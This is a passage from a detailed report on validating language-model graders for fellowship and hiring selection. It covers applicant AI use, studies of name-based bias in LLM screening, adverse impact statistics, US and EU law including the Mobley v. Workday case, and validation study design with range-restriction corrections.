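Without a detector, reviewers will guess which essays are machine-written. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to make this judgment, and their answers were well above chance (AUC = .70) but much less accurate than commercial detectors. Of the essays that staff suspected, GPTZero classified about a third as human-written. Staff gave suspected essays lower ratings, even after adjustment for the essays' quality and whether they were machine-written. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for hundreds of other applicant characteristics. Unmeasured differences between applicants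 could explain some of this, but a penalty based on guesses is hard to defend.

### Choosing a response

| Response | What the score then reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI | The applicant's own work, if everyone complies | Honest applicants compete against people who ignore the ban |
| Use a detector | The same, with some machine-written answers removed | Misses borrowed ideas; catches people who only wanted their English corrected |
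| Allow AI and grade the result | What the applicant and the tool produce together | The tool may do nearly all of it |
| Supervise the test live | Work under known conditions | Staff time, scheduling and nerves |
| Question applicants about their submission | Whether they understand it and can defend it | Favours people who speak well under pressure |

Banning language models doesn't by itself stop applicants from using them. The master's programme in Isley and colleagues' study made applicants sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, yet 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly machine-written. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones, so rejecting everyone who submitted such an essay would have removed a much larger share of international applicants.

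The main argument for allowing AI is that researchers use it at work. Someone who can direct a model well, notice when it is wrong and improve the result may be the person a laboratory wants, and a test without AI would not measure these skills. Allowing it also means that honest applicants are no longer at a disadvantage to those who would break a ban. Hume's first test shows that this can work when the task is hard enough for people to add something to what the model does.

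The argument against letting applicants use language models is that the score may measure the model they used, or the subscription they could pay for. In Pagan and colleagues' study, the two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop wrote the lowest-rated letters. Pagan and colleagues treat these as the only option for people who can't pay, but several companies also offer free versions of their chatbots. Free versions usually have tighter limits than paid ones, though, and the difference between models could matter much more on a long technical task than it does for a cover letter. An organisation can remove most of this advantage by giving every applicant the same model, with the same limits, inside the test. It can also record what each applicant asks the model to do.

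Live supervision is the most direct way to prevent substitution, but it is expensive for a large pool. Questions about submitted work cost less because staff only need to ask them of applicants who pass the first stage. If staff standardise the questions and the scoring, this step also serves as a short structured interview. The AI interviews that Aka and colleagues studied similarly checked the skills that applicants claimed.

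The fellowship could let applicants use AI for the critique and tell them it will ask about their answers. Applicants who pass the written stage would have a 15-minute call in which staff change one fact about the experiment. For example, staff might say that the new method still wins after the researchers removed the overlap between training and test questions, then ask what the applicant would check next. Calls with 100 people would take 25 hours. Someone who used a model to improve a critique they understood should do well, but someone who pasted in an answer probably won't. The fellowship should rely more on the call than on the written score, although it also needs to test the call against later performance.

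### What happens to older evidence of validity

Galdin and Silbert's results show that evidence of validity can quickly go out of date. Their scores predicted successful work before ChatGPT's release but not afterwards, even though the scoring method, kind of job and website stayed the same.

How far older findings still apply depends on how applicants produce their material. In-person structured interviews have changed little, so the research on them still applies, but answers to the same questions written at home have changed a great deal. A fellowship that found in 2021 that its essay scores correlated .25 with mentors' ratings can't assume that they still do, even if the question, rubric and grader are the same.

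A programme may also be unable to detect a fall in validity from its own records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from .25 to .05, it would need data on about 375 fellows from before the change and as many from after it. A programme that admits 50 people a year would need more than seven years of data from each period. It has to judge much sooner whether the scores are still valid, by checking whether applicants still produce their answers under the conditions in which the scores predicted performance.

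## Auditing for adverse impact and meeting the law

A grader can predict performance and still pass one group of applicants much less often than another. Psychologists and American lawyers call this adverse impact. It can have two causes. An applicant's apparent identity may affect the grade, for example if the same answer gets a lower mark under a woman's name. Or the groups' applications may differ in something the rubric rewards, such as publications or fluent English. Most studies of this problem in language models test only for the first cause.

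### Tests that change the applicant's name

The usual test is to submit the same application under different names. Economists first used it on human recruiters. In one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied that experiment's design to 14 language models. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to inviting each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023,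 favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues think developers may have overcorrected for bias at first and later reached a nearly neutral result. That is plausible, but the early end of the trend is based on a single model.

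Tests of more recent models have found little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran put 40 full names on 12 applicant profiles for hiring, and did the same for lending and medical triage. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 differences between groups was significant. The models rated profiles with Black names about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues also found little or no bias in four open-weight models by race or ethnicity, or against Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

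Castleman and colleagues found a preference in the same direction as Gao found in most newer models. When they made models choose between two equally qualified candidates, the models picked white men least often, but GPT-5 chose all groups at nearly equal rates. The differences shrank or reversed for a sales role that required German.

Other studies have found penalties for women or Black applicants. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, combining two genders with six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each version. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions across all five models, whether the model was prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. Differences by race were less consistent.

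Besides names, the male and female versions used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, to imitate how people often write about each gender. Keita and colleagues therefore retested 300 résumés with four models. With identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they played the ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played the senior expert. Replacing female-coded words with male-coded ones raised it in every case. A fellowship can reduce this risk with a rubric that scores what applicants did and ignores how they describe themselves.

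Keita and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies that found different patterns. In An and colleagues' study, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

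Several differences between the studies could explain why their results conflict. They tested models from different years on different tasks, such as estimating a salary or choosing whom to interview. Some signalled identity with a name alone, while others added pronouns, awards or memberships. The fellowship therefore can't assume that its grader favours any particular group, or that it favours none. The fellowship needs to test the grader by swapping names on its own past applications, with the same prompt and model it will use for selection.

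Human review may not correct a biased grader. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which biased recommendations from language models changed human reviewers' decisions.

### Selection rates among real applicants

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2025) compared Eightfold's hiring software with nine language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. All four authors work for Eightfold, which sells the software. Software first removed names and other personal details from the résumés. The researchers counted everyone who scored at or above a model's median as selected, then calculated impact ratios, which divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group.

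The lowest ratio for any racial group ranged from .64 for OpenAI's o3-mini to .81 for DeepSeek R1. Gender ratios were closer to equality, from .85 to almost 1. For GPT-4o, the lowest racial ratio was .77, which compares Native American applicants (59% selected) with Asian applicants (77%). GPT-4o selected Black and white applicants at much closer rates, 66% and 69%.

Since the résumés had no names, these gaps probably reflect other differences in their content, only some of which may be relevant to the job. Removing names also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a college or membership can still reveal someone's background.

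Eightfold's own product did best, with a lowest racial ratio of .96 and an AUC of .85, compared with an AUC of .77 for the best language models. Eightfold had an interest in this result, and the AUC reflects employers' decisions to interview, make an offer or hire, which recruiters may have made after seeing Eightfold's scores.

These ratios come from a lenient cut-off. GPT-4o's selection rate for Black applicants was .86 of its rate for Asian applicants. If scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, that ratio corresponds to a gap of about 0.32 standard deviations between the group means. If only the top 10% of Asian applicants passed, the same gap would produce a ratio of about .55.

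### Why a programme needs both kinds of test

A name-swap test checks whether the grader scores the same application differently when the applicant's name changes. An outcome audit compares how often real applicants from each group advance, and a grader can pass either test while failing the other.

Suppose the fellowship's rubric gives two points for an unpaid research placement, and men in the applicant pool are more likely to have had one. Changing "James" to "Emily" leaves every score the same, but women are less likely to reach the cut-off. Conversely, if a grader takes 0.3 standard deviations off every woman's score, but the women's applications are stronger by the same amount, the selection rates will be equal and only a name swap will reveal the penalty.

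Name swaps also give more precise estimates than outcome audits, which can use only the people who applied. Researchers can create as many pairs as they can pay to score, and Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs for each model in the race test.

### Running an outcome audit

The fellowship should ask for gender, ethnicity, age and disability on a separate, voluntary form and store the answers where neither the grader nor the reviewers can see them. An ID number lets one staff member link the form to results later. Staff should report how many people declined to answer, because they may differ from those who answered. European data protection law treats ethnicity and health as sensitive, so a programme recruiting in Europe needs a specific legal basis for collecting this data.

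Staff then calculate each group's selection rate at every stage and from application to offer, because stage results alone can be misleading. If women pass each of three stages at 85% of the men's rate, every stage is above the four-fifths mark that American regulators use as a warning sign, but women receive offers at 61% of the men's rate.

Take a first stage in which the grader passes 60 of 400 men and 21 of 200 women. The rates are 15% and 10.5%, so the impact ratio is

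10.5 / 15 = 0.70

This is below four-fifths. To see whether chance could explain the gap, staff can compare the rates with a z test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the combined rate, 81/600 or 13.5%. The difference is 4.5 percentage points and the denominator is about 2.96 points, so z is about 1.5, below the 1.96 required by the usual 5% threshold. If the grader really passed men and women at the same rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

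The result is a warning, but it does not establish whether there is adverse impact. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about .44 to 1.12. If three more women had succeeded, the ratio would have reached .80. With the same rates and about 1,000 applicants, the difference would have been statistically significant.

The four-fifths rule can also raise false alarms. If a grader gave 400 men and 200 women the same 13.5% chance of passing, one group's pass rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's about 31% of the time. In a very large pool, a ratio of .95 can be statistically significant but matter little. Staff should therefore report the ratio, its confidence interval and the result of the significance test together.

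Competitive programmes are especially likely to have low ratios, because small differences between averages become large differences among the highest scorers. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the higher-scoring group's cut-off is z standard deviations above its average, the other group's selection rate is

1 − Φ(z + d)

where d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. When the top 10% of the higher-scoring group pass, z is 1.28. With a gap of 0.3, the other group's rate is about 5.7% and the impact ratio is about .57.

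| Gap between averages (standard deviations) | Ratio if 50% of the higher-scoring group pass | If 20% pass | If 10% pass | If 2% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .92 | .87 | .84 | .78 |
| 0.3 | .76 | .63 | .57 | .46 |
| 0.5 | .62 | .45 | .37 | .27 |

If 10% of the higher-scoring group pass, a gap of only 0.12 standard deviations lowers the ratio of the two groups' pass rates to .80. In a name-swap test, Vohra and Ravikiran measured an advantage for Black names of about 0.04 standard deviations, which would give a ratio of about .93 at the same cut-off.

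If the ratio is low, staff should compare the groups' average scores on each criterion, since one criterion may account for most of the gap. They can then read a sample of answers to see whether that criterion rewards better research or just having had more opportunities, and whether the grader applies it as written.

### What small cohorts can show

Fewer candidates remain at each stage. Suppose 12 of 60 male finalists and 3 of 30 female finalists receive offers. Women receive offers at half the men's rate, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about .37.

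It could also hide a real problem. In the earlier example, if the grader's true pass rates were 15% for men and 10.5% for women, a programme with 400 male and 200 female applicants would have only about a one in three chance of a statistically significant result. For smaller groups, such as Black women or applicants with a particular disability, one round may contain too few people for a useful estimate.

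The fellowship can pool several rounds if the applicants, questions and grader have stayed similar. It should compare men and women within each round before combining the results. Otherwise, a change in who applies could create a gap in the combined results that didn't exist in any single round. In the meantime, it can run name-swap tests on hundreds of old applications.

### Whether the same score predicts the same performance

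Unequal selection rates don't by themselves show that a score is inaccurate for one group. Once the fellowship has performance data, it can test for differential prediction, meaning that people from different groups with the same score go on to perform differently. Staff fit an equation to the data:

performance = a + b × score + c × group + e × score × group

with group set to 1 for women and 0 for men. If c and e are both zero, one line describes everyone. If c is positive and e is zero, women perform better than men with the same score, so a common cut-off asks more of women. If e is not zero, a difference of one point in the score predicts a different change in performance for women than for men.

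Small cohorts limit this test even more than comparisons of selection rates. With 35 male and 15 female fellows, the programme would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.85 standard deviations. With ten such cohorts, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations.

Noise in the scores can create a difference without any bias. Suppose two groups differ in average skill by δ, performance depends only on skill, and the grader's scores equal skill plus random error. The average scores will also differ by δ. Within each group, however, a score one point higher predicts only as much extra skill as the scores' reliability, because some of the difference between scores is noise. The equation therefore accounts for a gap of only reliability × δ, and leaves

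(1 − reliability) × δ

unexplained. With a skill gap of 0.30 standard deviations and a reliability of .60, members of the lower-scoring group would perform about 0.12 standard deviations worse than others with the same score. If the grader also underrated that group, the two effects could cancel out and make a biased score look fair.

The outcome measure can be biased too. If mentors underrate women by the same amount as the grader does, women will seem to perform exactly as predicted. Blind expert reviews of finished work are a useful check on this bias.

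### The trade-off between validity and diversity

Some methods that improve prediction also widen the gap between groups. A fellowship can estimate the effect before it adds a test. For two scores with equal weight, the gap in the total is

(d₁ + d₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the gaps on the separate scores and r₁₂ is the correlation between them within groups.

Suppose a structured interview has a validity of .42 and a gap of 0.25 between groups, while a reasoning test has a validity of .31 and a gap of 0.80. Their scores correlate at .30. Adding the reasoning test raises validity from .42 to about .45 but widens the gap from 0.25 to 0.65. If 10% of the higher-scoring group pass, the impact ratio falls from .63 to .27. Few programmes would accept such a large fall for this small gain in validity.

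The trade-off between validity and adverse impact looked much worse when psychologists put the validity of reasoning tests at .51. Berry and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, recalculated it using the lower validity estimates from Sackett and colleagues' revision. They concluded that leaving out mental ability tests generally sacrifices little or no validity and substantially reduces adverse impact between Black and white Americans. Raising the impact ratio to .80 still required some loss of validity, but less than psychologists had thought.

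These results come from conventional methods, so they might not apply to a grader's scores. The fellowship can still compare several reasonable sets of weights for its rubric. In the MATS data, equal weights predicted mentors' rankings as well as the weights staff had chosen. If two sets of weights predict equally well, the fellowship can use the one with the smaller group gap.

It should make that choice before scoring and apply it to everyone. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against employment discrimination, forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Adding points to women's scores after a poor audit result would break this rule.

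### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit over automated screening began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to collect and screen applications. Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

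Workday argued that the law did not apply to a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a traditional task such as rejecting applicants. Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor whose tool screened out everyone from historically Black colleges without employers' knowledge. The employers would not have discriminated intentionally, so without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be responsible.

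The order dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, the legal theory that covers neutral-looking practices with unequal results. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the number and timing of the rejections helped make these claims plausible. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

In June 2026, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. A grader that marks applicants down for a year without work could face the same objection.

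The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to sue on behalf of much larger groups. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's reply of 10 November. Workday argues that employers, not its software, decided whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

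An organisation that buys a grader remains responsible for its own selection decisions, even if the vendor can share liability under the ruling on agents. Missing records are also a practical problem, because an organisation that doesn't know which applicants its grader scored, or which groups they belonged to, will struggle to investigate or answer a complaint.

### Federal rules in the United States

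The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below .80 as evidence of adverse impact. The Guidelines make exceptions for small samples and for ratios above .80 where the difference still matters in practice.

When a selection method has a disparate impact, Title VII requires the employer to show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact. Agreement between a grader and the employer's own reviewers would be weak evidence that the grader's scores are job-related. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures accept evidence that scores predict performance, or that a test samples important parts of the job. An employer can therefore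 defend a well-designed work sample before it has any outcome data.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give lower priority to enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, now plans to withdraw the Guidelines. *The Big Ten*, a summary of the commission's agenda by the employment law firm Constangy, lists the withdrawal as a final rule. By October 2026, the plan had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

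In July the commission also proposed a rule that would end employers' demographic reports to the agency (EEOC, 2026). On 8 December it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Those reports cover employees, so they could not have shown how a grader treated applicants.

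Withdrawing the Guidelines would not change Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. Applicants could still sue, as Mobley did, and states could still enforce their own laws. The four-fifths calculation would remain a convenient statistic.

### New York City, California, Colorado and the EU

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It applies when an employer uses an automated score to replace or substantially assist its judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that give scores, it compares the share of each group scoring above the median, which is close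 to what Anzenberg and colleagues did. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require evidence of validity, so a published audit doesn't necessarily show that a tool is fair or that it works. A competitive programme should also calculate ratios at its real cut-off, since the table above shows how much lower they can be there.

California's rules on automated decision systems in employment, which took effect on 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to these systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Whether an employer tested for bias can help or hurt its defence. From 1 January 2027, separate privacy rules apply to businesses above certain sizes that use automated technology for important decisions, including hiring. Those businesses must notify applicants and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Nonprofits are generally exempt from the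 privacy rules but are still covered by the discrimination law.

In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI, including hiring tools. Legislators postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and its contents have remained in dispute. An organisation recruiting there should follow the current statute, because summaries of the 2024 version may describe duties or dates that no longer apply.

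The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, document the system and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Organisations that use them must arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that they are using it. The Act can also cover an organisation outside the EU if the system's output is used there. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The official consolidated text gives the date in force.

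### Whether the law covers stipended fellowships

American courts decide whether a fellow is an employee by looking at facts such as who controls the work, so calling the payments a stipend doesn't settle the question. A fellow who carries out a laboratory's projects under its direction is more likely to count as an employee than one who receives a grant for independent research.

Title VII can also protect people who are not employees, because it forbids employers to discriminate in admission to apprenticeships and other training programmes that they control. But it applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, and the separate law on age discrimination applies only to those with at least 20, so many small research organisations fall outside both. California's discrimination law generally applies to employers with at least five employees, and it specifically covers selection for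 unpaid internships and for training programmes that lead to employment.

Another federal law, Section 1981, bans intentional racial discrimination in making contracts, whatever the size of the organisation. A fellowship agreement may well be a contract, so a programme that gave extra points to applicants of one race could face a claim even if its fellows were not employees and it had only a few staff.

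New York City's audit law covers candidates for employment and promotion, so a fellowship that is not a job is probably outside it. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes both recruitment and decisions about admission to educational and vocational training institutions, and a research fellowship could fall under either. The programme should get legal advice before applications open, because some duties, including New York's audit and notice requirements, apply before the grader scores anyone.

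## Designing the validation study

Suppose an AI safety organisation receives 1,200 applications a year and admits 120 people. Its grader has passed the checks on old applications, and staff now want to know whether the scores predict research performance. SIOP (2024) states that its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* apply to every selection method, including those that use AI, so a language model grader needs the same kind of evidence as an interview or a written test. Under SIOP's separate guidance on AI-based assessments, organisations should also document how they developed and scored an assessment, so that someone else can audit it.

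The American Uniform Guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) contain more detailed technical standards, but their legal position is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that they were unlawful because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. OPM, the US government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring rules. The dispute is about liability for disparate impact, and the guidelines' advice on measuring validity is still sound.

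### Before applications open

The study starts with a job analysis. Staff could ask ten mentors to list what fellows do in a typical month and rate how much each task affects the quality of a project. Staff then match every rubric criterion to a task, and every important task to an outcome measure. If a criterion such as "motivation for AI safety" matches no task, staff can drop it or test separately whether it predicts who stays in the field.

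The job analysis also shows who belongs in the same study. Under the Guidelines, an organisation can combine jobs that involve substantially the same major work. Fellows who run experiments on language models probably qualify as one group even if their topics differ. Fellows who write policy papers do a different job, and adding them to enlarge the sample would make the result harder to interpret.

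Staff then freeze the grader and record the exact model version, the prompt, the rubric, any scored examples, the settings, the number of runs they average and the program that converts files to text. They also keep every raw response. The company behind the model may retire it before the last outcomes arrive, and switching to a newer model halfway through would mean testing a different grader. Staff should therefore ask about retirement dates or choose an open-weight model that they can store.

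Next, staff register their plan by depositing a dated copy somewhere they can't edit it. The plan names one main outcome, the smallest validity that would make the grader worth using, how many cohorts the study will include, and how the analysis will handle people who leave early. It also sets a date for the main analysis. If staff test the result after each of three cohorts and stop as soon as it reaches the 5% significance threshold, a grader with no validity has about an 11% chance of passing.

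The Guidelines also warn against relying on the few predictors or outcomes that worked, and against testing weights on the people used to fit them. Staff who want to adjust the rubric's weights should fit them on one cohort and test them on the next.

### Scoring applicants and collecting outcomes

The grader scores every applicant, including those staff would reject for other reasons, because staff will later need to know how widely scores vary across the whole pool. Staff save the scores before anyone makes a decision.

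One person who neither selects nor mentors fellows keeps the scores. Mentors, outside reviewers and whoever assigns projects must not see them. If they did, the scores could influence fellows' projects or ratings, and this criterion contamination could by itself create a correlation between scores and outcomes. The Guidelines require safeguards of this kind for any outcome that relies on judgement. Fellows shouldn't learn their own scores either, since they might mention them to a mentor.

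Staff set dates in advance for collecting outcomes, such as weeks 6 and 12 for mentors' ratings and a month after the fellowship ends for the blind expert reviews. Fixed dates keep the ratings comparable, because a mentor who rates a fellow after the fellow's paper has won a prize has different evidence from a mentor who rates one in week 12.

The study needs to include fellows who leave early. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) uses simulations to show that selection on the outcome distorts correlations just as selection on the predictor does. Including only fellows who finished a project would be selection on the outcome. When someone leaves, staff can ask the mentor for a final rating and have the experts review whatever work exists. Some data will still be missing. In *Admission testing for higher education*, the admission committee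 rejected nobody, but some applicants chose not to enrol and others dropped out, so the researchers still had to correct for range restriction.

### Comparing the grader with people and a CV count

A grader that predicts performance may still be a waste of money if a simpler method predicts it equally well. Two people should therefore score the same files with the same rubric, without seeing the grader's scores. Each should read the files of all 120 fellows and of perhaps 200 other applicants, chosen at random to show how widely human scores vary in the pool. At 15 minutes a file, this takes 160 hours in total.

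The other comparison is a CV count that a spreadsheet could calculate, such as one point for each research paper, year of research experience and piece of published software, up to a limit. Staff set the point values before they see any outcomes. If the grader does no better than this count, the organisation should use the count, which is cheaper and easier to explain to applicants.

To measure added validity, staff first predict performance from the human scores and the CV count, then add the grader's score and see how much more variance it explains. This needs more data than showing that the grader predicts anything. Ignoring the CV count, if human scores and grader scores each correlate .20 with performance among fellows and .50 with each other, adding the grader raises the explained variance from 4% to about 5.3%. A study would need about 560 fellows for an 80% chance of detecting that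 gain. If the two scores correlate only .20 with each other, the gain is 2.7 percentage points and about 275 fellows would be enough.

An organisation that wants the grader to replace human readers must instead show that it isn't much worse than they are. With the same figures and a correlation of .50 between the scores, a study would need about 330 fellows for an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of .15, and about 750 for a shortfall of .10. Staff should report the difference with its 95% interval, because a study of 120 fellows could easily find "no significant difference" even if the grader were much less accurate.

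### How selection hides a useful score

Suppose the organisation admits the 120 applicants with the highest grader scores. Across all applicants, scores and performance are each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Performance means the outcome as the organisation measures it, including noise.

The average performance of applicants with a given score is then ρ times that score, and the variance around this average is 1 − ρ². Admitting only high scorers narrows the range of scores, but it changes neither the slope of the line nor the variance around it. If the standard deviation of scores among those admitted is u, the variance of their performance is ρ²u² + 1 − ρ², and the correlation among them is

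observed r = ρu / √(1 + ρ²(u² − 1))

Solving for ρ gives the correction formula behind the dispute over published validities, where U = 1/u. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) takes this correction for direct range restriction from the psychologist Robert Thorndike.

For normally distributed scores, u depends only on the share of applicants admitted:

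u = √(1 − λ(λ − z))

where z is the cut-off and λ is the average score of those above it. When the top 10% get in, z is 1.28 and λ is 1.755, so u is about 0.41. A true validity of .35 then becomes

.35 × .41 / √(1 + .35² × (.41² − 1)) ≈ .15

The number of fellows needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% threshold is approximately

n = (2.80 / arctanh r)² + 3

Detecting a correlation of .35 would take about 62 people, but detecting the .15 that remains would take about 340, or nearly three cohorts. If .35 were the correlation with a perfect measure of performance, and the study used one mentor's ratings with a reliability of .65, it would need about 540 people. Leaving out fellows who quit would also increase the number needed. If the weakest tenth quit and were missing from the data, it would rise from 340 to about 470.

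The organisation can avoid much of this loss by keeping the grader out of its decisions for one year. Human readers choose the cohort, and the organisation sets the grader's scores aside until the outcomes are known. Suppose the readers' scores have a validity of .30 and correlate .50 with the grader's. If the organisation admits the readers' top 10%, the expected correlation between the grader's scores and the fellows' performance is about .26, and about 110 fellows are enough to detect it. One cohort could then provide as much evidence as three cohorts selected using the grader.

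Such a "shadow" year requires people to read all 1,200 applications, which takes one reader 300 hours at 15 minutes each. But an organisation that can't spare that time even once will wait nearly three years for an answer, and will reject about 3,000 people on an untested score in the meantime.

### When a correction is legitimate

The direct formula applies only if the grader's score alone decided who got in. Sackett and colleagues call this "exceedingly rare" in hiring. Mentors usually interview the finalists, and their opinions also affect who gets in. Staff then cannot work out U from the admission rate, because admitting 10% of applicants on several kinds of evidence narrows the spread of the grader's scores less than admitting the top 10% on the grader's score alone.

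Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated a university that adds an entrance test score to school grades and admits the applicants with the highest totals. They set the test's true correlation with success at .60 and the grades' at .20, and made test scores and grades uncorrelated. When the top 20% got in, test scores and grades correlated −.71 among the admitted students, because anyone with a poor test score needed excellent grades. The test's correlation with success fell to .37 in this group.

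Even after an adjustment for this effect, the direct formula's estimates were too low by .10 on average, and by .14 when only 10% of people were admitted. Methods designed for indirect selection were off by no more than about .03 on average, but with 100 people admitted out of 1,000, a single estimate was still typically off by about .10 in either direction.

The formula for indirect selection uses the total on which staff based their decisions. If x is the grader's score, y is performance and z is that total, then

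corrected r = (r_xy + K r_xz r_yz) / √((1 + K r_xz²)(1 + K r_yz²))

where the correlations on the right are those among fellows, and K is the variance of the total among applicants divided by its variance among fellows, minus 1. In the shadow year, it would turn the observed .26 back into .35.

This formula requires a total for every applicant. So do the newer methods that Pfaffel and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no outcomes, which treat rejected applicants' performance as missing data and fill it in many times with plausible values. These methods assume that, once the analysis includes the recorded scores, whether someone's outcome is missing is unrelated to how well they would have performed. The assumption fails if a mentor chose people on a good hunch that nobody recorded. Interviewers should therefore record a score before they discuss a candidate.

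Researchers disagree about how much to trust corrected figures. Pfaffel and colleagues argue that they are generally closer to the truth than uncorrected ones, even when the assumptions don't quite hold, and Zimmermann and colleagues report that SIOP recommends making these corrections routinely. *Predictive validities* (2009) argues that corrected figures are untrustworthy until someone has tested the assumptions, including that performance rises in a straight line with the score and varies around that line by the same amount at every score. It also criticises analysts of the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, for correcting upwards for range restriction while dismissing the downward correction for fitting weights to the same data.

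Ignoring range restriction certainly biases the result. But a study of the top 10% of applicants contains no information about the other 90%, so the correction assumes that the relationship between scores and performance is the same for them. That assumption could be badly wrong if the grader recognises hopeless applications but can't rank good ones, as seemed to be the case for the grant panels whose scores hardly distinguished between the projects in their top fifth.

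A correction also can't make a small study more precise. With 120 fellows and an observed correlation of .15, the 95% interval runs from −.03 to .32. The direct formula raises the estimate to .35 but widens the interval, which then runs from −.07 to .64. *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany*, which had outcomes for only 22.7% of applicants, used both the indirect formula and the missing-data method. When two methods agree, an arithmetic error is less likely, but both may share a false assumption about the rejected applicants.

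A cautious organisation would report the uncorrected correlation first. Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for noise in the ratings before correcting for range restriction, because the reliability estimate normally comes from the people who were selected. If their rule of conservative estimation doesn't allow the correction for range restriction, the organisation can say that its figure is probably too low, without claiming to know by how much.

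### Four ways to get the data

| Design | Cost and delay | Main ethical problem | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore past cohorts | Staff time and model fees; weeks | Past applicants did not agree to it | Whether scores separate fellows whom people chose earlier |
| Test current fellows and staff | A few hours per person; weeks | People may fear for their jobs | Whether scores and performance go together in people who already have training |
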